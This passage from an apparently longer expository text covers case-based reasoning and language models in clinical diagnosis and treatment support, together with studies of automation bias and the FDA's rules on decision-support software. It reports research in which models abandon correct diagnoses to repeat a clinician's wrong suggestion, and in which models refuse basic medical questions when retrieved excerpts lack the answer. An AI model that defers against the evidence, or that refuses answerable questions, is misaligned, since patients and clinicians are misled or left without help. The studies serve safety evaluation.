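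Diagnoses are also difficult to adapt because there is often no intermediate step between one disease and another. A program can change a dose from 500 to 250 milligrams, but if the earlier diagnosis was pneumonia and the new patient has a swollen calf, it has to drop the diagnosis and start again. CASEY could adapt its answers because each was a network of causes and evidence, and it could replace parts of that network, which isn't possible when a case stores only the name of a disease.

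Many developers therefore built programs that only retrieved similar cases, leaving the doctor to notice any decisive difference between the old case and the new one. These programs did nothing to prevent a doctor from copying an answer that was wrong for the new patient.

Treatment offers more scope for simple adaptation, because drug references already list many of the reasons not to give a drug. ICONS, the German system for antibiotic treatment in intensive care, took this approach. A laboratory may need a day or more to identify the bacteria causing an infection, and a seriously ill patient can't wait that long. ICONS looked for earlier patients with a similar infection and copied the whole set of antibiotics that had been suitable for them. It then removed any that were contraindicated for the new patient, for example because of an allergy or pregnancy.

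Suppose four drugs were suitable for an earlier patient with no contraindications: piperacillin with tazobactam, ceftazidime, meropenem and levofloxacin. The new patient is pregnant and has had a mild rash after taking penicillin. The program removes levofloxacin because of the pregnancy and piperacillin with tazobactam because of the rash, since piperacillin is a penicillin. The doctor can then choose between ceftazidime and meropenem.

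This method can only remove drugs from the list. If the earlier patient had been pregnant and the new one was not, levofloxacin would already be missing, and the program would withhold a drug that the new patient could take. ICONS avoided this problem during retrieval by excluding any earlier patient who had a contraindication that the new patient did not share, so adaptation only had to delete drugs.

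The contraindication check did not depend on the retrieved case, so it could catch a dangerous drug even if the case was a poor match. But it could not detect that the new patient had a different infection or an unrecorded allergy.

### Language models that follow the wrong case

Given the records of Mary and Oprah, a current language model can explain, without any repair rules, that either ECG pattern is evidence of a thickened left ventricle. But it has no separate justifier. The same model usually reads the retrieved case, adapts its solution and decides whether the case applies at all, so misleading text can affect all three steps.

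Irrelevant details can change a language model's diagnosis. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT and Gemini on 52 clinical scenarios. Both models gave the same diagnosis every time the testers reworded a scenario without changing its clinical content. When the testers added plausible but irrelevant details and left the decisive evidence unchanged, Gemini changed its diagnosis in 40 per cent of the altered scenarios and ChatGPT in 30 per cent. A vendor who reported only the results for reworded scenarios would make a model look much more reliable than it is.

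*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* directly tested the effect of misleading evidence. For each of 318 cases, the researchers chose a wrong diagnosis, wrote weak and strong evidence for it, and inserted that evidence at different points in the case. The stronger evidence made models more likely to submit the wrong diagnosis and reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. Evidence inserted late still shifted the models towards the wrong answer. A retrieved case with similar findings to the new patient's but a different diagnosis could have the same effect.

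The apparent source of a diagnosis also affects models' answers. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models received all the evidence in a case over several turns, followed by advice from a clinician or layperson that named a wrong diagnosis. The table shows how often their final answers were still correct on a private set of dermatology cases and two sets based on medical exam questions.

| Source of the wrong advice | Dermatology | MedQA | MedMCQA |
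|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 34.1% | 29.8% | 45.7% |
| Layperson | 61.0% | 51.5% | 68.3% |

The clinician's and layperson's messages differed in wording as well as stated source. In a control that changed only the stated source, the gap was smaller, with 64.9 per cent correct after a clinician's advice and 71.8 per cent after a layperson's. The wording therefore probably explains part of the larger gaps.

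The models could have declined to answer, but most of their new errors repeated the diagnosis the clinician had suggested. When GPT-5-mini switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after a clinician's message, the new answer matched the suggestion in 87.9 per cent of cases. For MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, the figure was 97.2 per cent.

*ROUNDS* tested advice, not retrieved cases, so these figures don't show how often a similar patient's case would mislead a model. But a case from a hospital's records includes a clinician's diagnosis, and if the software labels it as one, the model may give it similar weight to the advice. A designer can guard against this by having the model diagnose the patient first, then showing it the cases and asking again. If the diagnosis changes, the software can show the clinician which case prompted the change and how that patient differed from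 the current one.

### When retrieved text does not help

Retrieved text may also fail to improve the answer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports that, in an expert evaluation of the standard method, adding retrieved evidence did not by itself make answers better. The researchers examined whether the search found relevant passages and whether the model used them. They also counted references that the model had supplied on its own, which matched none of the retrieved passages. A hospital that measures only the final answer can't tell which of these problems it has, and improving the search won't help if the model overlooks good evidence.

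*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026) shows how a poor search or source can make a model's answers worse. Adding retrieved guideline text slightly lowered the scores of MedGemma-27B and of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on reading comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. The models sometimes refused to answer because the excerpts lacked the information, even for questions as basic as which cells HIV mainly infects. When the testers excluded questions for which a model had said the guidelines were insufficient, retrieval improved Llama's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones. A system could therefore skip retrieval for simple questions, if it can recognise them.

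Retrieval can help overall and still produce bad matches. In *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (2025), clinicians rated answers with retrieval higher for accuracy and overall quality than answers without it. The improvement was smaller for vague questions, such as one about "unexplained fatigue". Retrieval sometimes returned texts that were close in meaning to the question but not clinically relevant, or that dealt with a different stage of care. For example, a similar patient's record from after surgery may be a poor guide when doctors are still deciding whether to operate.

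Average accuracy can hide this mixture of help and harm. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly without similar cases. With them, it corrects eight of its errors but misdiagnoses five patients it had previously diagnosed correctly. Its accuracy rises to 83 per cent, but the two totals don't show the five new errors. Testers should count corrections and new errors separately, then look at what the newly misdiagnosed patients have in common.

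Several of the models in these studies, such as Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-5-mini, are small or have successors. Stronger models may resist misleading text better, so a hospital needs to test the exact version it plans to use. For retrieved cases, the most informative test would pair each new patient with a stored patient who closely matches except for one finding that changes the diagnosis.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

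Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits pointed out in 1987 that a program can judge a physician's plan far more easily than it can create one. The same may be true of a language model's plan. Drug treatment is a natural place to start such checks because many limits on drugs and doses are already written down.

*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines similar cases with such limits to recommend antibiotics for hospital patients with pneumonia. A language model summarises each patient's admission note and laboratory report, and an embedding search then finds the five most similar earlier patients and their antibiotics. A second search retrieves passages from treatment guidelines. Physicians also wrote rules about contraindications, drug combinations and doses for patients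 with poor liver or kidney function. The software puts all this into the prompt, and the model writes the recommendation.

The team had records of 233 patients from one Beijing hospital and 98 from another. It kept 70 of the 233 for testing. Two respiratory physicians reviewed the records and decided on a reference treatment for each patient. Zhang and colleagues scored the recommendations with F1, which combines two shares, the share of recommended drugs that are in the reference treatment and the share of reference drugs that the system recommends. If the reference is levofloxacin alone and the system recommends levofloxacin and ceftriaxone, the two shares are 0.5 and 1, and the F1 score is 0.67.

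The results below are for DeepSeek-V3 on the 70 test patients. In the last column, a recommendation counted as a match only if its dose, frequency and route were also correct.

| Similar cases | Guidelines | Rules | Drug (F1) | Drug and dose (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.811 | 0.754 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.784 | 0.712 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.743 | 0.647 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.716 | 0.595 |
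| No | No | Yes | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| No | No | No | 0.491 | 0.408 |

Removing the similar cases from the full system hurt performance the most, whereas in MED-COPILOT guidelines had helped more than similar patients. The model may have learned from the cases how this hospital prescribes. The reference treatments started from the hospital's orders, which reflect local preferences, so a model that had learned those preferences would score well even if another drug were just as good. With only 70 patients, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

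At the second hospital, the full system scored 0.850 for drug and dose, compared with 0.313 for the model alone. This is encouraging, but the second hospital was probably an easier test. Quinolones, the group that includes levofloxacin, made up 72 per cent of antibiotics there, compared with 40 per cent at the first hospital.

Respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of the system's errors. They considered 43 safe but not ideal and two potentially unsafe. In both unsafe cases, the system had not adequately accounted for the patient's liver or kidney function, although the physicians' rules covered this. The model received the rules as text, and no mechanism enforced them. Physicians also examined a random sample of 50 recommendations and found no misapplied rules, but a sample of that size can easily miss an error that occurs in one patient in 50.

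Physicians wrote the rules, but the check was not independent, because the model that proposed the drug also had to apply them. ICONS separated proposing from checking, and its program deleted contraindicated drugs whatever the retrieved case contained. A hospital can do the same with a language model. Ordinary software can take the drug and dose from the finished recommendation, look up the kidney result in the laboratory system and block any dose above the limit. The software should not take the kidney result from the model's summary, because an error there would also make the check unreliable.

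Even a separate rule check covers only what its designers thought of and what the records contain. Zhang and colleagues had no reliable data on body weight, so their system couldn't fully assess weight-based doses. Guidelines and bacterial resistance also change, so the rules have to be updated. More seriously, every patient in the study had entered hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. If a doctor had admitted the woman with the swollen calf under that diagnosis, the system could have recommended a safe antibiotic at the correct dose and left the clot in her lung untreated.

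### Scoring a diagnosis against the case text

Checking the diagnosis itself is harder because there is no table of limits to consult. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried a statistical check. They gave a second language model the description of a patient, followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and calculated how predictable each proposed diagnosis was as the next piece of text. The measure, called perplexity, is

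perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

where N is the number of word pieces in the diagnosis and each p is the probability that the model gives to one piece after reading everything before it. If a diagnosis has two pieces with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, its perplexity is 5. If both have a probability of 0.02, it is 50. A lower number means that the diagnosis is more predictable from the text.

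The team used 392 published case reports and the lists of up to ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for them in 2023. Physicians had already marked which of the 11,698 diagnoses were correct. The team scored the diagnoses by perplexity, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model. The median perplexity was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for incorrect ones. If you pick a correct and an incorrect diagnosis at random from the whole collection, the correct one has the lower perplexity about two times in three.

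A doctor needs to choose between the diagnoses on one patient's list, and for this the score did badly. The correct diagnosis had a lower score than every wrong one in only about a quarter of the lists that contained it. The models' original order was much better:

| Model | Lists with the correct diagnosis | Correct one first, original order | Correct one first, by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
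| GPT-4 | 340 | 214 | 82 |
| Bard | 269 | 123 | 64 |
| LLaMA2 | 214 | 90 | 54 |

Sorting the lists by perplexity would have reduced the number with the correct diagnosis at the top from 427 to 200. Hirosawa and colleagues advise against using perplexity alone to reorder or filter diagnoses. They also report that the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average of the wrong ones in 88 to 91 per cent of lists, but a few very unlikely diagnoses can raise that average enough to make this an easy test to pass.

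The wording of a diagnosis also affects its score. For one patient, "soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 12.2 and "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, although physicians accepted both as correct. A common disease name may score well because it appeared often in the model's training data. Some of the case reports may also have been in that data, since a medical journal had published them all in 2022, and this would make their correct diagnoses easier to predict. Hirosawa and colleagues suggest scoring each diagnosis against the wrong patient's description as a control. If the score stays just as low, it depends little on the patient.

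The scoring model is independent of the model that proposed the diagnosis in that a different company trained it, but both probably learned from much of the same public text and may share its biases. Both also receive the same description of the patient, so if nobody wrote down the swollen calf, both will assign pneumonia a high probability. If the software adds retrieved cases to the description before scoring, a misleading case that led the first model to a wrong diagnosis can also raise that diagnosis's score.

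Asking a second model to review the first one's answer carries a similar risk, because the reviewer starts with a suggested diagnosis, as the models in *ROUNDS* did. The reviewer should therefore make its own diagnosis from the original record before it sees the first answer. If the two diagnoses differ, the clinician has a reason to examine the patient again or order another test. In the woman's case, a scan would reveal the clot.

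## Presenting advice to clinicians

A doctor can overlook correct advice or accept wrong advice, and the way a program presents its answer affects both. With most medical programs of the 1970s, the doctor entered a case, answered the program's questions and waited for its conclusion. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that this model was overambitious and was one reason so few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs. They included their own group's program, INTERNIST-1, in this criticism. A year later Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed that the model wasted doctors' skill at observing patients and gave them too little control over the consultation.

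### From oracle to toolkit

A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type in the findings and watch the program reach a conclusion. Miller recalls the group realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. They are more likely to need help with one part of it.

The group's next program, QMR, ran on a personal computer and used the same disease profiles to answer smaller questions, in seconds or at most a few minutes. A doctor could use it as a textbook, asking which diseases resemble acute gout, or enter a few puzzling findings. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR ranked 135 possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis (an infection of the heart's inner lining) at the top. It could still run a full consultation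 like INTERNIST-1's.

QMR could also criticise a diagnosis that the doctor proposed. It listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and unmentioned findings worth checking next. If a doctor had proposed pneumonia for the woman with the swollen calf, the list of explained findings would have included her fever and cough but not her calf, and the doctor would have had to notice the omission. A program that criticises diagnoses should therefore also list the findings that the diagnosis does not explain.

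With QMR, the doctor chose the question, selected the findings and decided which of the 135 possibilities deserved a test, but still had to use the old vocabulary. Before QMR became a commercial product, its builders gave free copies to physicians who registered for a tutorial lasting three half-days. They found even very capable doctors could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. The doctors expected functions QMR lacked and overlooked some it had. Those who became regular users had worked on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales later faltered because buyers got too little training, although the effort of entering a case may also have discouraged them.

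MYCIN's builders worked hard to make it convenient. It corrected obvious spelling mistakes, accepted abbreviated answers and could explain its reasoning. But according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, it was never routinely used for patient care.

### The cost of entering a case

Entering a case can take far longer than reviewing the advice. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* timed doctors and medical students using ISABEL, a program that suggests diagnoses they may have missed. They took a median of six minutes to enter the findings of a simulated case and record their own decisions. ISABEL displayed its suggestions in under two seconds, and they took a median of one minute to review them and make any changes. Consultants needed 42 seconds for the review, and students nearly four minutes.

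A faster computer would have saved almost none of that time. According to a summary by AHRQ, a US government health research agency, Miller had concluded in a 1994 review that diagnostic programs are most likely to succeed where hospital systems already capture the data. The family doctors interviewed for *Requirements analysis for an AI-based clinical decision support system for general practitioners* likewise wanted the software to take patients' data from their practice system.

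A doctor who pastes an unedited note into a language model and just reads the answer is using it as a Greek oracle again, only faster. The doctor can also ask which findings count against pneumonia, which is close to QMR's critique function. As the QMR tutorials showed, many users will not think to do this unless someone shows them or the software has a button for it.

### When the advice appears

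QMR gave advice only when asked, so it could not help a doctor who was confident of a wrong diagnosis and didn't ask. A program that interrupts can reach that doctor, but people learn to dismiss interruptions that come too often. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. A designer can limit interruptions to cases where the program's conclusion strongly conflicts with the doctor's, but the program then needs information about what the doctor thinks.

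Software can ask for the doctor's diagnosis before showing any advice, as in the ISABEL study. The doctor then has to form an independent view, and the software can show where its advice differs. This also creates a record of how often the advice changed a diagnosis for better or worse. The drawback is the extra step, where a busy doctor may enter whatever comes to mind.

It is uncertain how much the order matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US clinicians to see a language model's analysis either before or after giving their own. Average accuracy was 85 per cent when the model's analysis came first and 82 per cent when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. The main argument for having clinicians give their own analysis first is that it protects against wrong advice, but the model in this study was usually right. Testing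 that argument would require many more cases in which the model is wrong.

### What the doctor sees

The same program can present its results in several forms. The table shows how four might look for the woman with the swollen calf, using the two stored cases from the earlier example and equal weights.

| Form of advice | On the screen | Left for the doctor to work out |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Pneumonia | Whether anything else is possible |
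| Ranked list | Pneumonia, then pulmonary embolism | Which findings separate the two |
| Criticism of the doctor's diagnosis | Pneumonia does not explain the swollen calf | What does explain it |
| Similar patients | A man with pneumonia (4 of 5 findings) and a woman with an embolism (3 of 5) | Whether the calf matters more than the fever and cough |

A list of possible diagnoses is safer than a single answer if it includes the right one, but a list of 135 is of little use to a doctor with ten minutes. Criticism of a doctor's diagnosis is useful only if the doctor already has one in mind. Cases of similar patients take the longest to read, and the doctor still has to judge how they differ from the current patient.

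A program can also present its reasoning by asking for one finding at a time. *Conversational case-based reasoning in medical decision making* (McSherry, 2011) describes CBR-Confirm, which picks the most common diagnosis among the closest cases and asks the question most likely to confirm it. It scores each possible answer by taking the answer's frequency in cases with the diagnosis, subtracting its frequency in the other cases, and dividing by the number of possible answers to the question. In McSherry's example, 15 of 24 adults should not wear contact lenses. Reduced tear production occurs in 12 of those 15 and in none of the other nine, so it scores (12/15 − 0/9)/2 = 0.4, the highest of any answer. The program therefore asks about tear production first, and if it is reduced, no further questions are needed.

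Before answering a question, the user can ask CBR-Confirm why it matters. The system then reports whether the expected answer would confirm the diagnosis or count against a competing one. It also displays a graph of the diagnoses among the closest cases and updates it after each answer. On a set of heart scan data, the method was 84.3 per cent accurate while asking for only about half of the features, which could save a doctor a lot of typing.

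CBR-Confirm cannot report that nothing in the case base fits. If it runs out of questions and the closest cases still have different diagnoses, it gives the most common diagnosis among them, breaking ties in favour of the diagnosis with more cases in the whole case base. A patient with an illness that is not in the case base therefore gets a common diagnosis. PROTOS handled this better, because it could report that no category fitted.

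The simplest remedy is to set a minimum similarity score, but a score of 0.8 may mean that the cases differ in one trivial finding or in the decisive one. The screen can instead show how many stored patients resemble this one and which of this patient's important findings appear in none of them. If the system uses a language model, software outside the model has to do this, because the model can write a fluent answer even from five poor matches.

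### Cases that produced the answer and cases found afterwards

Showing a similar past patient explains a program's diagnosis only if that case helped to produce it, as it does in a case-based program. Some other programs reach a diagnosis another way and then search for a past patient to display beside it.

This later search can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. For the woman with the swollen calf, the embolism case was the closer match once calf swelling had triple weight. Suppose a language model diagnoses her with pneumonia and the software then searches only for similar patients with pneumonia. It will show the doctor the man with pneumonia, but not the patient with a clot who was a closer match. The software would give a fairer picture if it searched cases with any diagnosis.

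With retrieval-augmented generation, a doctor cannot easily tell whether a cited case influenced the diagnosis. The model had the retrieved cases when it wrote its answer, but it may have reached the same diagnosis from its training alone. A hospital can check by removing a cited case and running the model again several times. If the diagnosis stays the same, the answer did not depend on that case.

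People who are shown a similar case to explain a program's decision after it has been made may become more tolerant of the program's errors. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) had people judge a program that identified handwritten digits. Participants who saw similar digits from the program's training data considered its mistakes less wrong than did those who saw no examples. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, singles out this effect on how people understood the program's errors as the study's main result. An example can show why an error was understandable, but that does not help the patient.

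### How convincing cases are

Early user studies mostly asked whether people found cases convincing. Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues (2003), in a study that Gates and colleagues call a landmark, found that cases convinced people much more than rules did. Dónal Doyle and colleagues (2006) used cases to explain hospital admission decisions for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. Users preferred a case near the borderline between admission and discharge, which was not always the most similar one. Jean-Baptiste Lamy and colleagues (2019) got a very positive response to a visual display of similar breast cancer patients, but from only 11 people.

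Gates and colleagues tested how best to present a case. They recruited 110 people, of whom 89 correctly completed all 12 rounds. In each round, a program predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on facts such as how much the person had drunk and for how long. The explanation took one of four forms:

- the most similar earlier drinker
- the same case with a table of similarities and differences
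- the same case with the comparison written out in sentences
- the most similar drinker over the limit and the most similar one under it

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how good and how convincing it was, and on whether they would trust the program's future decisions. The pair of opposing cases got the lowest ratings, averaging 0.3 to 0.4 points below the table on all three questions. Ratings for the single case, the table and the written comparison did not differ significantly. Nor did ratings differ significantly between participants who had answered the program's questions one by one, as with CBR-Confirm, and those who had filled in a form.

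None of the 12 rounds measured whether participants made better decisions. About half of the program's predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which. Whether a prediction was wrong affected its ratings, but Gates and colleagues could not be certain that wrong predictions scored lower. The participants were mostly young, and 90 per cent had a background in science or technology. Judging a drinker takes only common sense, so the results may not apply to doctors reading about a rare disease.

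A doctor may need the unpopular pair of cases most. For the woman with the swollen calf, the pair would show the pneumonia patient beside the embolism patient, and the calf would stand out. This display is less convincing because it gives the doctor a reason to doubt the recommendation. Doyle's group found that opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong. A vendor who chooses a display by its ratings could easily drop the one that helps doctors catch errors.

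### Doctors with retrieved images

Studies in which doctors diagnose real images with and without seeing similar ones come closer to measuring whether the similar images improve decisions, and their results differ. In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis with Chest CT*, Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) had eight readers diagnose 80 scans of scarred or inflamed lungs before and after seeing similar scans with known diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 46.1 to 60.9 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from looking at the scans a second time.

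*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of help for people diagnosing photographs of skin growths. When the program showed a probability for each possible diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. Showing similar images with their diagnoses did not improve accuracy. People shown similar images must still judge the resemblance and weigh the diagnoses themselves, which the program has already done when it shows probabilities.

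The probabilities helped because they were usually right. When Tschandl and colleagues altered the program to favour wrong diagnoses, it misled participants at every level of experience, including experts.

### Accepting wrong advice from a language model

In *ROUNDS*, language models gave up correct diagnoses after a clinician suggested a wrong one. Clinicians can do the same when a model suggests a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations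 for three of the six cases.

The physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they appeared, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points means that scores on the three cases with errors were about 23 points lower.

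The experiment was small, and a current model would probably be wrong in fewer than half of such cases. But each error could do more damage if errors were rarer, because a doctor who has seen 50 good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one. The physicians were free to ignore the model and had just learned why they might need to, so training alone is weak protection.

Similar results with older kinds of AI suggest that the problem is not specific to chatbots. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but left much of it. The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For the inexperienced, the figures were 79.7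 and 19.8 per cent.

### Whether explanations and citations help

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations reduce overreliance by letting clinicians see why a program is wrong. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. Some then received advice from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased advice alone, and by 9.1 points when a heatmap also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the heatmaps often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

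Written explanations might work better than heatmaps, which are crude, but fluent text can also persuade people even when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were not clinicians, so the result is only a hint that citations could help doctors.

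A citation helps only if it supports the statement beside it and somebody opens it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that about 30 per cent of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from the sources it cited. Newer models may cite more accurately. A hospital can check a sample of a product's citations and log how often clinicians open them. If clinicians almost never do, the citations may make the advice look reliable without helping anyone check it.

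Showing doctors similar patients poses the same problem. Even when the record is genuine and the match is close, one patient's pneumonia is weak evidence that another patient has it. Listing the differences before the similarities, and including the closest patient who had a different diagnosis, would at least give the doctor something to check. None of these experiments has tested that display on clinicians who received wrong advice from a language model.

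### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. An act of Congress from 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
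- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these criteria is still legal, but it remains a device under the agency's oversight. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers also remains a device under that oversight.

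For the last criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients and the data required. The software or labelling should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the method, so that clinicians can assess whether the data used represent their patients. The output should identify missing, corrupted or unexpected values in the individual patient's data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is. They are not binding, and a developer may use another approach if the clinician can still review the basis for the software's advice.

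A case-based product can meet part of this by showing the matched patients and how each finding compared, if it also describes where the cases came from. The makers of a product built on a language model may have trouble describing its data if the model's developer has not disclosed the training text. Listing the retrieved guidelines would cover only some of what the answer was based on.

Under the guidance, software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment, rather than a list of options, normally fails the third criterion. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

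FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the last criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that predicts the long-term risk of a heart attack could qualify for the exemption from enforcement, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours could not. Software that advises an emergency physician whether the woman with the swollen calf has a clot would therefore probably be a device, even if it showed its reasons clearly.

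The agency argues that overreliance increases when people must act quickly. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) studied 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned 7 per cent of initially correct estimates. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

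The heatmap experiment showed that clinicians can miss errors even when they have the means to review the advice. FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Before buying a system, a hospital can run its own test by giving its clinicians written cases in which some of the advice is wrong and counting how many errors they catch with each display.

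In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models (FDA, 2026). MedTech Dive, a trade publication, noted that the paper was not new policy or guidance and that the agency would take comments until 19 October. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

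## Adding new cases and keeping the knowledge current

Every patient a hospital treats could become a new case, but the record is often not ready to store when the patient goes home. The woman with the swollen calf might still have a diagnosis of pneumonia at that point. Before adding her to the case base, someone has to answer four questions:

- Has a test, an operation or the later course of the illness confirmed the diagnosis?
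- What happened to her after treatment, and has enough time passed to know?
- Is she already in the case base, perhaps through an earlier visit or a record from another hospital?
- Did the system's own advice influence the diagnosis?

Duplicate cases count one patient several times. If the system stores three visits for the same clot, those visits can outweigh two other patients who had pneumonia. Different patients with identical findings are not duplicates, and a system that estimates how common a disease is needs all of their cases.

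The system's influence on the diagnoses it stores is easy to overlook. If it suggests pneumonia and the physician therefore orders no scan, the final diagnosis will be pneumonia, and the record will look like a physician's independent judgement. The record should therefore include the diagnosis the physician made before seeing the advice, the advice itself and any test result that depends on neither. Many good cases will have no such result. Excluding them would leave mostly patients whose illness happened to lead to a scan or an operation, so the system can keep these cases, labelled "unconfirmed", but leave them out of its votes and counts.

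### How one error supports the next

Suppose a program gives the majority diagnosis among the three closest cases. Its case base has two pneumonia patients who share four of the woman's five findings and one embolism patient who shares three. Four patients with all five findings then arrive one after another, and all have an embolism. The table compares a program that stores its own advice with one that stores the confirmed diagnosis.

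| Patient | Closest cases, storing its own advice | Advice | Closest cases, storing the confirmed diagnosis | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pneumonia, 1 embolism | Pneumonia | 2 pneumonia, 1 embolism | Pneumonia |
| 2 | 3 pneumonia (1 its own error) | Pneumonia | 2 pneumonia, 1 embolism | Pneumonia |
| 3 | 3 pneumonia (2 its own errors) | Pneumonia | 1 pneumonia, 2 embolism | Embolism |
| 4 | 3 pneumonia (all its own errors) | Pneumonia | 3 embolism | Embolism |

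The program is right from the third patient onwards if the stored diagnoses are confirmed. Otherwise it stays wrong, though its advice looks better supported each time. The closest case scores 0.8 for the first patient and 1.0 for the others, and the vote goes from two against one to unanimous. Even if a physician found the clot in the fourth patient and stored the right diagnosis, the three earlier errors would still outvote it.

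*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a program that answers clinicians' questions about intensive care records. For each question, a language model writes a short piece of code to search the records, using four similar past questions and their code as examples. The program began with 100 examples and worked through 2,392 questions under four storage rules.

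| What the program added | Accuracy | Examples at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 100 |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Answers that matched the answer key | 38.9% | 1,012 |

Storing every case gave worse results than storing none. The team used an answer key in place of a human reviewer. Human reviewers make mistakes, so a hospital would probably do somewhat worse than 38.9 per cent. The team also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a stronger one would make fewer errors to store.

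Notes written by AI can also spread errors. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real clinical notes, had it write new ones, trained a fresh copy on those alone and repeated the process. In one collection, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222 after four rounds. In radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample. The test was extreme, because no hospital would train only on generated text. Mixing in real notes and filtering for quality largely preserved the variety. Still, a case base should record which parts of a note a person wrote, since a rare finding that the software left out will be missing from the case too.

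### What it cost to maintain INTERNIST-1 and QMR

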